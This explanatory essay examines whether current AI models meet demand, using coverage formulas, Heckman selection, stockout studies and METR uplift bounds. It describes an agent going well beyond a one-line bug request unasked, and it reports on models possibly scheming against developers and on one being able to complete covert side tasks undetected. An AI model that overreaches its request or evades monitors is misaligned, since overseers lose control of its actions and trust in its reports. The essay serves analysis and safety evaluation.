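# Selection bias in judging how much capability deployed AI needs

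## The question and the claim that current models are enough

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sell them in tiers. The most capable, known as frontier models, are expensive to train and run, while smaller ones do less but are much cheaper. Forecasters, investors and safety researchers all have reason to ask how much capability is enough, meaning how much people would use if they could have it. They usually judge this from what users do today, what users say they want and what existing tests contain. All of that evidence comes from people who had only the models of the time, so it may have selection bias, an error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases the question is about.

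Capability is what a model can do when someone gives it the task, the tools and a fair chance. Coverage is the share of the work people want done that a given model does well enough. Latent demand is work people would hand to an AI system if one could do it, whether or not they ask for it today. The claim that current models are enough means that coverage is already high and that little latent demand lies beyond it.

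### The airliner that stopped getting faster

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) suspects that current models are already good enough for much ordinary work. He borrows a parable from a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. Boeing developed the 747 around 1965, after many years of aircraft getting faster and larger, when some people thought commercial space travel would soon follow. The 747 was Boeing's second priority, after a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Supersonic aircraft were very noisy and too expensive to build and fly, and halving the time of an Atlantic crossing did not justify those drawbacks.

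Language models could follow the same path even if nothing stops them from improving. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, give some reason to expect further gains, but only with exponentially growing investment. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs rise about fivefold a year, and leaked OpenAI documents that suggest training costs of roughly $10 billion. At some point, the next improvement is not worth the money and energy it takes.

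Raffel has trouble imagining what a better model would add where current ones already help a lot. Someone who wants a taco recipe, for example, does not need a model that can settle Paul Erdős's mathematical conjectures. By many reports, recent open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) work as coding agents on modest consumer hardware and are nearly as useful as the closed frontier models of late 2025, provided they have good supporting software. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Raffel would therefore focus on shrinking good-enough models, and suspects that "big enough" is "quite a lot smaller than current frontier models".

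The essay's most vivid example is a bug fix. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic, a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and a one-line request to find out why it was there. He then went to deal with something in the house. While he was away, Fable opened several web browsers, devised its own way to take screenshots of their windows, changed the application's templates so that a simulated keystroke would open the faulty menu, and wrote a small web server to collect measurements from the page. The fix was two lines of CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The session would have cost about $12.11 at full price. Raffel argues that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and asks what the extra capability provided apart from the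 chance to be lazy.

Willison's account complicates this a little. Partway through, Fable triggered one of its safeguards and the session switched to Claude Opus, a less capable model. Opus had the full transcript, carried on with the same tricks, and found and tested the fix. This is close to the experiment Raffel proposes, and it supports his view, since the weaker model was enough once the tools existed. But the stronger model had improvised those tools. Willison had not asked for any browser automation and had thought some of it impossible. He would otherwise have had to prepare the tools himself, and he had left his desk.

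Reports from business point the same way as Raffel. In controlled tests of a system for handling supplier invoices, which Rui Yang Teo describes in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), the most capable and most expensive configuration did worst. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90 percent of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. (Ninety percent of a flagship's capability need not mean ninety percent of its coverage, since the missing tenth may be what some tasks depend on.)

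In November 2026 Chris Selland put the idea in business-school terms in the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*. Market leaders keep adding power for their most demanding customers until the product exceeds what ordinary customers can absorb, and cheaper rivals that are good enough take the rest of the market. Selland tests this against revealed preference, meaning what people's choices show rather than what they say they prefer. The evidence is traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. By late October it was handling over 190 trillion tokens (the small units of text by which developers charge) a week. This traffic can show only how people choose among the models on offer.

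In *Small Models Have Arrived*, Calvin French-Owen (2026) reports a fellow company founder's estimate that about 95 percent of the founder's own work is calls, nudges and follow-ups, and that very little of it needs "IQ 180" thinking. The estimate covers only one person's work, and the same founder says the companies would fail without a technical mind to solve the deep problems. A small share of the work can account for much of its value. French-Owen almost always codes with the most capable models and expects demand for them to keep growing.

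The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Just pick the smarter model*, thinks the whole position is nonsense. He first disputes how it calculates cost. Customers pay by the token but want solutions, so a model that costs five times as much per token but needs a tenth of the tokens costs half as much per solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, provides some support for this. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and on agentic coding benchmarks that model matched or beat Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task.

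Goedecke's other complaint, that people don't know what problems they really have, bears more directly on latent demand. A team that wants a sign-up bug fixed may also have an overloaded database and lost sign-ups that nobody has noticed, and a model just strong enough to fix the bug won't fix those problems. Goedecke offers opinion and experience here, but no measurements. The post also exempts batch processing, which is roughly what an invoice system does, so Teo's tests don't necessarily contradict it.

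The airliner comparison also leaves out how quickly AI may get cheaper. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, today's frontier performance will need a little over a third as much in a year and an eighth as much in two. Supersonic flight never got cheaper nearly that fast. Even if cost keeps most people from using frontier models at any given moment, that is little evidence of whether they would use the same capability once it became cheap. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that the current price war is already increasing demand.

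### Capability, autonomy and trust

Much of this argument treats three questions as one: how much capability the work needs, how much autonomy people want to grant an AI system, and whether they would still grant it to an untrusted model. Autonomy is how far the system decides and acts without a person approving each step. A model is untrusted when its developers cannot rule out that it would act against their intentions. Such a model may be well behaved even though nobody can show that it is.

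Raffel's essay is about capability and does not take up trust. What Raffel calls laziness is largely a wish for autonomy, since Willison wanted the scrollbar gone without having to sit there. Willison does take up trust, and ends the post alarmed at how much damage such an agent could do if it received malicious instructions. A hijacked model differs somewhat from an untrusted one, but both are more worrying when the agent can do more.

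*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses one example to show that capability and autonomy can vary independently. An agent of fixed capability gets the same request each time, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's role changes. That role ranges from directing the work or approving each action, at the lowest level of autonomy, to watching with little control beyond an emergency shutdown, at the highest.

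Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, have turned a similar idea into company procedure at ExxonMobil. They rate what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what the company allows it to do on another. An agent's permission can't exceed its capability, and considerations such as whether anyone could reverse a mistake determine how far below that limit it works. They compare the agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still has to ask first. They expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three levels of permission, where people still carry out, instruct or supervise the work, so some gap between ability and permission is deliberate. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they are given. Despite this distinction, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on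 capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests.

The capability a task requires can differ widely from the autonomy a firm wants to give the model doing it, as with supplier invoices. Reading an invoice, matching it to an order and preparing the payment takes modest capability, and on Teo's evidence the strongest configuration can make things worse. The firm may still want the model to have a lot of autonomy, because an accounts department that has to approve every line of several thousand invoices saves very little work. But a bad draft is easy to correct, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so the department might let a model it doesn't trust draft every payment and send none. Finding out why the firm keeps overpaying one supplier requires much more capability, yet the firm may well allow less autonomy,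 since a manager will want to follow the inquiry.

### Why the strongest models are the hardest to vouch for

*AIs at the current capability level may be important*, a May 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the possibility that developers might be unable to build models much more powerful than current ones while staying confident that the models are not scheming against them. The best trusted models would then remain about as capable as today's, however far the frontier moved. Greenblatt considers this plausible, especially if very powerful AI arrives soon, but expects the best trusted models to become much more capable.

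More also has to go right with a stronger model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described it as the best-aligned model the company had released, but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The card compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. A stronger model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or a misunderstanding. It also tends to solve problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, and because it usually succeeds, users have an incentive to watch it less.

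The evidence is also weaker for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview relies partly on the good record of earlier Claude models, but gives that record less weight than before because capability increased more than it had between previous releases. Mythos 5.1 had seen less internal use by its September assessment than Mythos 5 had by its own, which made the evidence somewhat weaker. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, though it does not think Mythos 5.1 is much better than Mythos Preview at undermining Anthropic's current oversight.

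Evidence can reduce trust in AI models. By August 2026, for example, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating.

Stronger models do not necessarily behave worse. In Anthropic's own tests, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. A small model can misbehave more often and still be easier to vouch for, because it could do or conceal less.

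### Who needs the answer

For people who forecast adoption, the answer determines where spending will go. If Raffel is right, most work will move to small, cheap models, and frontier models will have to earn their revenue from a minority of hard problems. If latent demand is large, customers will have uses for each new level of capability. Present use alone cannot show which is right, partly because some capability never reaches users. Anthropic has no plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so present use cannot show what customers would do with it.

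Safety evaluators have to decide which systems to prepare for, often well before those systems are widely used. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic treats the likelihood of serious harm as depending on both what models can do and how people use them. It considers such harm very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people review their work closely, and more likely if models routinely run significant technical projects with very little oversight, much as senior staff do. Which situation comes about depends partly on demand. If modest models satisfy nearly everyone, evaluators can focus mostly on systems they already understand fairly well. But if people want more than any trusted model can do, evaluators will have to prepare for untrusted models that work largely alone.

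The suspected bias is that the evidence understates demand for more capable, autonomous systems that nobody can show to be trustworthy, because people have adapted their work, wishes and tests to the models they had. The evidence could instead overstate this demand if enthusiasts are overrepresented in the samples and users overestimate how much AI helps them.

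## How fitting work to current models hides demand

Each task that people want done requires a certain capability and has a certain value to the person who wants it. Researchers see only the tasks that someone has attempted with AI, and people are less likely to attempt a task the further it lies beyond what current models can do.

Coverage can therefore be calculated for attempted tasks alone (observed coverage) or for all wanted tasks (true coverage). The selection bias is the difference between them. When observed coverage is higher, current models look closer to being enough than they are.

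### A hundred wanted tasks

Suppose the list has 100 tasks, and the time a task takes a skilled person is a rough guide to the capability it requires. Sixty tasks are short (under an hour), twenty are medium (one to eight hours) and twenty are long (more than eight hours). Users attempt all the short tasks, half the medium ones and none of the long ones. The model can do only the short tasks.

| Tasks | Wanted | Attempted | Done well enough |
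|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Long | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 60 |

The model succeeds at 60 of the 70 tasks that anyone attempts, so observed coverage is 86 percent. True coverage is 60 percent. A short formula gives the gap for any list:

$$\text{observed coverage} - \text{true coverage} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, s)}{\bar a}$$

Here *a* is the chance that someone attempts a given task, *ā* is the average of *a* over the whole list, and *s* is 1 if the model can do the task and 0 if it can't. The covariance, Cov(*a*, *s*), is positive when people are more likely to attempt tasks the model can do than tasks it can't. In the example, the covariance is 0.18 and *ā* is 0.7, which gives the gap of about 26 percentage points.

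Now suppose a better model arrives that can also do the medium tasks. Users respond as before, attempting everything the model can do and half of the next group up. They now attempt 90 tasks and the model succeeds at 80. True coverage has risen from 60 to 80 percent, but observed coverage has barely moved, from 86 to 89. Someone who looked only at attempted tasks would have found both models nearly sufficient. (The list also changes over time, because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks cheaper.)

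Counting tasks ignores how much each one is worth. If a short task is worth one unit, a medium task four and a long task twenty, the model covers 60 percent of the value in the attempted tasks but only 11 percent of the value in the whole list. These values are invented, and the gap would shrink if nobody would pay much for most of the long tasks. Raffel's case for smaller models depends partly on this being true.

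### What weighting can recover

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to the kinds of tasks that people attempt less often, just as pollsters often give more weight to young respondents when they reach too few of them. Each attempted task counts as one divided by the chance that someone attempts a task of its kind, so a short task counts once and a medium task twice. The ten medium attempts then represent all twenty medium tasks, and estimated coverage falls to 60 of 80, or 75 percent.

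That is still 15 points too high, and no weighting can remove the rest of the error. Nobody attempts the long tasks, so the data contains none to count more heavily. The same 70 attempts would appear whether the list had no long tasks, which would make the right answer 75 percent, or 200 of them, which would make it 21 percent.

A few attempts at long tasks help less than one might hope. Suppose each long task has a one-in-twenty chance of being attempted, and the other groups stay as they were. On average one long task is attempted, and weighting it as twenty brings the estimate to exactly 60 percent. But more than a third of the time none is attempted and the estimate stays at 75 percent, and when two are attempted it drops to 50 percent.

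The weighted estimate also depends on the medium tasks people attempt being typical medium tasks. They probably aren't, because users often have some idea of what will work. Suppose a slightly better model can do five of the twenty medium tasks, and users attempt those five and five others that fail. Weighting doubles the five successes to ten, so the estimated coverage of the short and medium tasks is 70 of 80, when the true figure is 65.

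Economists encountered this sort of informed choice when studying wages. They wanted to estimate what women in general could earn, but they could observe wages only for women with jobs, and women decide whether to take jobs partly based on what they could earn. Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977; published in *Econometrica* in 1979) showed that this missing-data problem has the same form as the more familiar problem of leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

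Heckman's set-up has two equations. One expresses the outcome, such as a wage, as a part that measured characteristics can predict plus an unexplained remainder. The other does the same for the person's inclination to work, and the wage is visible only if that inclination is above zero. When the two remainders move together, the wage remainders of people with jobs do not average out to zero. That average is the missing variable. If the remainders follow a joint normal distribution, it is proportional to

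$$\lambda = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

where *z* is the predictable part of the inclination in standard units, φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at that point and Φ(*z*) is the person's chance of working. The ratio is close to zero for people who almost certainly work and large for people who seldom do. The economist estimates each person's chance of working, calculates λ, and adds it to the wage regression as one more variable.

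For AI, the outcome is how well a model does a task, and the inclination is the user's willingness to try the model on it. The method could in principle correct for more than weighting can, but it needs information that usage records rarely contain. Heckman distinguishes censored samples from truncated ones, and an analyst can estimate the chance that a case would appear only if the sample is censored. A log of AI sessions is truncated because it lists only what people tried.

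The method also relies on the assumption of a normal curve, especially for tasks that people rarely attempt. Ideally, some factor affects whether a case enters the sample but doesn't affect the outcome. Without one, Method Atlas' *Heckman Selection Model* notes, the correction rests on the assumed normal curve alone. An employer could create such a factor by giving AI licences to a random half of its staff, which would change who tries a task but not how hard the task is.

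Heckman tested the method on 1967 survey data on women aged 30 to 44. He found that selection had an important effect on estimates of how much women work, but found little evidence that it affected estimates of hourly wages. So a very selective sample can still give roughly the right answer to some questions, and the 26-point gap in the example doesn't indicate how large the real gap is.

### Empty shelves

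Shops have a similar problem when a product runs out, because sales stop even though customers still want it. *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) measured the effect with 54 vending machines at Arizona State University. A wireless system reported each machine's sales and stock about every four hours. In most categories, a typical product was out of stock two or three percent of the time, but chocolate donuts were out of stock 18 to 21 percent of the time.

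The paper compares three ways of estimating demand. The usual method treats every product as available all the time. The second discards the periods in which a product ran out at an unknown moment. The third, the paper's own, keeps those periods and estimates which sales came before the product ran out and which came after. In the 2010 revision, this correction raised predicted weekly sales of chocolate donuts from a fully stocked machine by a little over a fifth. It hardly changed the figure for Snickers, which were almost never out of stock, and it raised predicted total sales by less than 3 percent.

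Conlon and Mortimer also simulated a week in which the two best-selling products in each category were missing. The corrected model's estimate of lost profit was 7.9 percent higher than the usual method's under one specification of demand, and 11.6 percent higher under another. The usual method's errors were modest overall but large where shelves were often empty. If AI follows the same pattern, evidence from use could be nearly right about short, routine tasks but badly wrong about long ones.

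Discarding the periods when products ran out made the predictions worse, lowering predicted total sales by 6 or 7 percent, because products tend to run out when people are buying a lot. An analyst who drops abandoned AI sessions as noise may make the same mistake, since users probably abandon more sessions when they ask for more than the model can do.

The AI data are worse than the vending machine data in one respect. Conlon and Mortimer knew which products were missing, and even the donuts were in stock about four-fifths of the time, so they could estimate demand from the many normal days. There are no such days for work that no model has ever been able to do. That work is like a snack that no machine had stocked, which would not have appeared in their data however many students wanted it.

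### Tasks cut down to fit

When donuts sell out, some customers buy something else, so sales figures understate demand for donuts and overstate demand for the substitute. Conlon and Mortimer call this forced substitution. Something similar happens when people trim a task until a model can manage it. For example, someone who wants a market study but doubts a model could produce one asks it to summarise five articles, then writes the study alone.

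The summary counts as an attempted task and a success. Suppose that for ten of the long tasks, people give the model only one short piece of each. There are now 80 attempts and 70 successes, so observed coverage rises from 86 to 88 percent, although the model has completed none of the long tasks. Weighting does not help, because the data record the short piece as the task instead of the long task the person wanted done.

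If a person can split a project into pieces, check each one and join them up in a few minutes, the smaller requests have met most of the need. Trimming the project still hides demand to the extent that the person would also have handed over the splitting, checking and joining. In a case like Goedecke's sign-up bug, the leftover part matters more because nobody asks for it.

### Wants that shrink to what is available

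Asking people what they want may not reveal needs that are hidden by what they currently do. Von Hippel (1986), in *Lead Users*, doubted that asking works in fast-moving fields, because most potential users of a very novel product lack the experience to describe their needs accurately. Von Hippel's *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988) describes the psychology behind this. In one experiment, people learned a roundabout way to measure out water with jars, and 81 percent of them kept using it on problems that had a simpler solution, while nobody in the comparison group used it. In another, people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers together were less likely to think of bending it into a hook.

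These were mostly small studies of puzzles, and von Hippel is inferring when he applies them to product needs. A stronger part of his argument is that judging an unfamiliar product takes a lot of thought. People have to identify the activities it could be used in and estimate what it would add to each. Then they have to invent the new ways of working it would allow and compare those with other ways of getting the same result. An office manager who has used AI only to polish emails would have to do all of this to say whether an agent that could run a month-long project would be useful.

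Von Hippel's example is the instant camera. Before Edwin Land invented the Polaroid, a survey that asked people to compare existing cameras could not have revealed a wish for instant developing, because no camera offered it. A broader conversation about taking photographs might have brought out annoyance at the wait for prints, but somebody would still have had to turn the annoyance into an idea for a camera. People can know what bothers them and have no idea what to ask for. (Von Hippel proposed consulting users who already face needs that others will meet later.)

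Von Hippel says this diagnosis does not extend to slower-moving fields such as steel and cars, where new models seldom differ much from old ones and ordinary users can judge them perfectly well. The same presumably holds for a language model that does familiar tasks a little faster or more cheaply. Users' answers become less reliable the more the proposed system differs from anything they have used.

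People may not want something because they have no experience of it, but they may also stop wanting it because they can't get it. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, the director of a small charity might once have wanted a thorough evaluation of every programme, found that the charity couldn't afford it, and now sincerely say that the charity doesn't need one.

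If people stop wanting ten of the long tasks done, the list shrinks to 90 and coverage rises to 67 percent without any change in the model. Whether that figure is wrong depends on its purpose. For judging how well off people are, it is hard to say whether their old or new wants should count, and giving up an unattainable wish can be sensible. Forecasting is easier because it only requires asking whether people would hand over the work once a model could do it. If they would, the ten tasks belong in the forecast.

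But an analyst could attribute any lack of interest to adaptation, and then no survey could ever show that models are good enough. Adaptation is a more credible explanation if people who said they had no use for a service start using it soon after it appears. If they try it and go back to their old habits, their earlier answer was probably right.

### Why experience may not correct the error

Users learn what models can do by using them, so they are more likely to correct overestimates than underestimates. Someone who overrates a model gives it a task, watches it fail and reconsiders, while someone who underrates it does the task by hand and learns nothing about the model. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the resulting bias toward pessimism, known as the hot stove effect, and shows that it arises even when people choose an option they think badly of less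 often, rather than avoiding it completely.

Suppose a model succeeds at 70 percent of medium tasks and 100 people each try it once. Thirty see it fail, conclude that it is useless for such work and never try again. The other seventy keep using it and eventually learn the true rate. The average estimate of the success rate settles at 49 percent, even though everyone is relying on their own experience. If the model later improves to 90 percent, the thirty who left have no reason to notice.

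De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) reach a related result about human supervision of machines in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. They model an expert who oversees a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Experts in the model learn whether the machine was right only if they decide to act, a limitation the paper calls verification bias. Under some conditions the expert hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never fully dismissing it. The expert can also wrongly conclude that the machine is better, so missing feedback can produce too much trust as well as too little.

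Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, apply this to AI at work. People usually see whether the AI was right when they follow its advice, but when they ignore it, they don't see what would have happened if they had followed it. Learning is also hard because performance varies so much between tasks that success at one is a poor guide to another, and because new models arrive within months, sometimes before users have formed a fair view of the old ones. Some people also think their own case is too unusual for a machine. Qi and Wang mention patients who doubt that an automated diagnosis could account for their circumstances.

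These arguments are theoretical and treat people as learning alone, so they probably overstate how long the error lasts. Colleagues show each other what works, developers advertise, and people read about successes at things they would never have tried. These sources probably help most with work that many people share. A task unique to one firm gets no such publicity, so the firm may keep doing it by hand long after a model could do it.

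### Why demand can jump near a threshold

If people hold work back until a model is good enough, use may stay low while capability improves and then rise quickly. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, derive a version of this from a model of a single worker. The worker has a fixed amount of time and can do the job with different mixes of tasks. An AI tool produces its own fixed mix of tasks, but the worker must spend time supervising it. The worker adopts the tool if

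$$\chi \cos\phi > \varrho$$

where χ is the tool's capability, meaning how much it produces per hour of supervision, and ϱ is the value the worker produces in an hour alone. The angle φ measures how far the tool's mix of tasks is from the mix in which extra help would be worth most to the worker. A perfectly aimed tool has an angle of zero and is worth using as soon as χ exceeds ϱ. A badly aimed tool has to be more capable to earn its supervision time.

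Below the threshold, the worker uses no tool, even one with the ideal mix. Just above it, the range of acceptable angles widens quickly. A tool 1 percent above the threshold is worth using if its mix is within about 8 degrees of the ideal. That margin grows to 16 degrees at 4 percent and 25 degrees at 10 percent. Koren and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why people rush to adopt a technology when it goes from not quite good enough to just good enough.

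Three things suggest a gentler rise in practice. First, the angle grows steeply, but the share of all possible task mixes within it grows more slowly when a job has many kinds of task. With three kinds, the share grows roughly in proportion to the excess capability, and with more than three it grows slowly at first. Second, even if the range of uses widens quickly, the amount of use can begin close to zero just above the threshold. Third, the model describes one worker, and total demand would jump only if many workers had thresholds close together.

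Koren and colleagues also show that each tool a worker already uses can raise, but never lower, the standard the next one must meet, because the new tool has to beat what the worker can do with the old ones. This supports the idea that good-enough models can satisfy the market, since someone well served by a cheap model has less to gain from an expensive one. This argument does not apply where the cheap model contributes nothing.

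The same model gives a reason to distrust time-use data as a guide to demand. A person may spend hours on a task because the job requires it, or because they are good at it. Extra help is most valuable on tasks that matter to the job but are hard for the worker, and the worker may do little of these because they are hard. A consultant who is quick with slides and slow with statistics may spend the week on slides. Someone reading a log of that week would infer demand for a slide-making tool, when help with the statistics might be far more valuable.

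### When the bias vanishes or reverses

By the formula, the gap between observed and true coverage is zero if people attempt the tasks a model can do and the tasks it can't at the same rate, as they would if someone assigned tasks to AI at random. It is also zero if the model can do everything on the list, even if people leave many of those tasks unattempted. If Raffel is right that people want little beyond what current models can do, the gap will be small, no matter how timid users are.

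The bias reverses when people save AI for hard work. Many do a five-minute task themselves because explaining it would take as long. Suppose users attempt only half of the short tasks in the example, all of the medium ones and half of the long ones. The model then succeeds at 30 of 60 attempts, so observed coverage is 50 percent, ten points below the true figure. This makes current models look worse than they are. A sample of enthusiasts who enjoy looking for a model's limits could have the same effect.

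Overconfidence distorts the evidence differently. In Qi and Wang's model, a project succeeds with probability

$$1 - e^{-\alpha s - t}$$

where *s* is the scale of the AI system, α is how effectively scale turns into success at the task, and *t* is the time the worker spends checking and correcting the result. A worker who overestimates α checks too little and takes on more projects. Over some range, a larger system then leads to fewer successful projects in total. The firm's usage figures would look like growing demand for autonomy, since more work would be passing through AI with less review, and part of that demand would disappear once people noticed the errors. Until they did, their own reports would overstate coverage too.

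People may also hold work back for reasons unrelated to capability. Suppose a firm withholds twenty of the sixty short tasks because a mistake would be serious and nobody can vouch for the model, much as ExxonMobil sets permission below ability. The model then succeeds at 40 of 50 attempts, so observed coverage is 80 percent, while true coverage is 60 percent. Fifty wanted tasks are now missing from the data, but the current model can already do the twenty short ones, so a more capable model would not lead the firm to assign them. The firm would need better evidence that the model is safe to use, or would have to be willing to proceed without that evidence.

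## Old tasks, new tasks and the bounds they give

When a model becomes able to do a new kind of work, people shift their task mix (the set of tasks they spend time on) towards tasks that AI has made quicker. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a result on how this shift affects estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or the value of their output.

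### Three measures of uplift

METR calls the tasks a person would do on a typical day without AI the old tasks. The new tasks are the ones the same person chooses once AI is available, and some of them may not involve AI at all. Write $t^0_j$ for the hours task *j* takes without AI, $t^1_j$ for the hours it takes with AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ for how many of that task the person does before and after AI arrives. Then

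$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Each is the time a list of tasks takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift in value lets the list change. It is the value of what the person produces in a day with AI, divided by the value of what they produced in a day without it. METR's result is that

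$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, assume that a person has a fixed amount of time, knows how long each task takes and chooses the most valuable mix of tasks. They also assume that AI makes some tasks faster and none slower, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

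Suppose uplift on old tasks is *L*. With AI, the person could do *L* times as much of everything on the old list in a day, which would be worth *L* times as much as before. If they choose a different list, it must be worth at least that much to them, so value has risen by a factor of at least *L*.

Now suppose uplift on new tasks is *N*. Without AI, the new list would take *N* days, so in one day the person could have done 1/*N* of each task on it, for 1/*N* of the list's value. They did the old list instead, so the old list must have been worth at least that much. The new list is therefore worth at most *N* times the old one.

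METR credits these inequalities to the economist A. A. Konüs, who derived them in 1924 for the cost of living. When prices change, we can estimate how much more money a household needs to live as well as before from the cost of either its old shopping basket or its new one. The true figure lies between the two estimates, because people buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap. METR applies the same reasoning with hours as the prices.

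### Documents and pull requests

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

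The old list of tasks used to take eight hours and now takes six, an uplift of 33 percent. The new list takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 50 percent. The uplift in value falls between these two figures, at a point that depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, value rises by 41 percent.

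In METR's harder case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each. The uplift on old tasks is now 67 percent and the uplift on new tasks is 200 percent, with value up 124 percent. The same formulas show what happens if pull requests become faster still:

| Pull requests become | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
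|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times faster | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 20 times faster | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.5 |
| 100 times faster | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

The old list contains four hours of documents that AI doesn't speed up, so uplift on old tasks can never reach 2. Uplift on new tasks has no such limit, because the new list fills up with pull requests, each counted at the full time it would have taken by hand. The bounds are therefore close together when AI helps a little, but so far apart when it helps a lot that they are nearly useless.

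### What one list can show about need

An analyst often has only one of the two lists. Cunningham (2026) calculates what each implies in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a January draft. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times faster, and those tasks took 10 percent of a person's time before AI. Output then rises by at least 8.7 percent, but it could rise by 40 percent if the faster tasks can readily replace other work, and by 400 percent if they can replace it completely. If the tasks instead take 10 percent of the person's time after AI, output rises by at most 40 percent, and the gain is smaller the more readily the tasks replace other work.

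A sample of work from before AI gives a lower bound on AI's value because it leaves out the tasks people took up once AI made them feasible. A sample of current AI work includes those tasks, but it gives an upper bound because it counts the hours they would have taken without AI, even though nobody would have spent those hours.

The proof requires only that tasks get faster, so it also applies when a better model replaces a worse one. The old list is then the tasks people do with today's models. Suppose the engineer in the harder case gets a new model that makes pull requests another four times faster. The uplift would be 60 percent measured on the engineer's current work and 150 percent measured on the work the engineer moved on to. The actual gain in value would be 100 percent.

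This gives the suspected bias a definite direction, at least for people who choose their tasks well. Raffel's taco recipe is an old task, and a better model adds little to it. To show that a better model adds little overall, Raffel would also need to show that people would not bring it different tasks. Neither list includes tasks that no model can do yet.

### Cadillac tasks

METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean tasks that people do only because AI has made them much easier. The image comes from a draft by Cunningham, who compares AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, when one might have expected all cars to get cheaper. Cunningham also imagines a way to turn lead into gold that cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. The invention is worth almost nothing if judged by what people spent on gold before it. But if someone now spends 1 percent of their income on gold, they would need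 about twice their income to buy everything they buy now if gold were still at its old price.

One of the two METR economists began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. But he had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that it was worth little relative to the time it would have taken, so Cunningham and Whitfill think it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had risen enormously.

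That argument depends on the phrase "relative to its cost". If someone didn't build an app when it would have taken 300 hours by hand, but did when it took half an hour, we can infer only that it was worth at least half an hour and less than 300 hours of other work. Earlier tools can narrow the range. The economist had not found the apps worth the effort with Claude Opus 4, so they were worth less than the time that would have taken, which was presumably much less than 300 hours.

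Kwa (2026) uses similar reasoning to set a lower bound on the value of what he calls barely useful code. His examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI makes most people there less than 25 times faster at such work, and they still choose to do it. Work of this kind that would take an hour by hand must therefore be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core coding.

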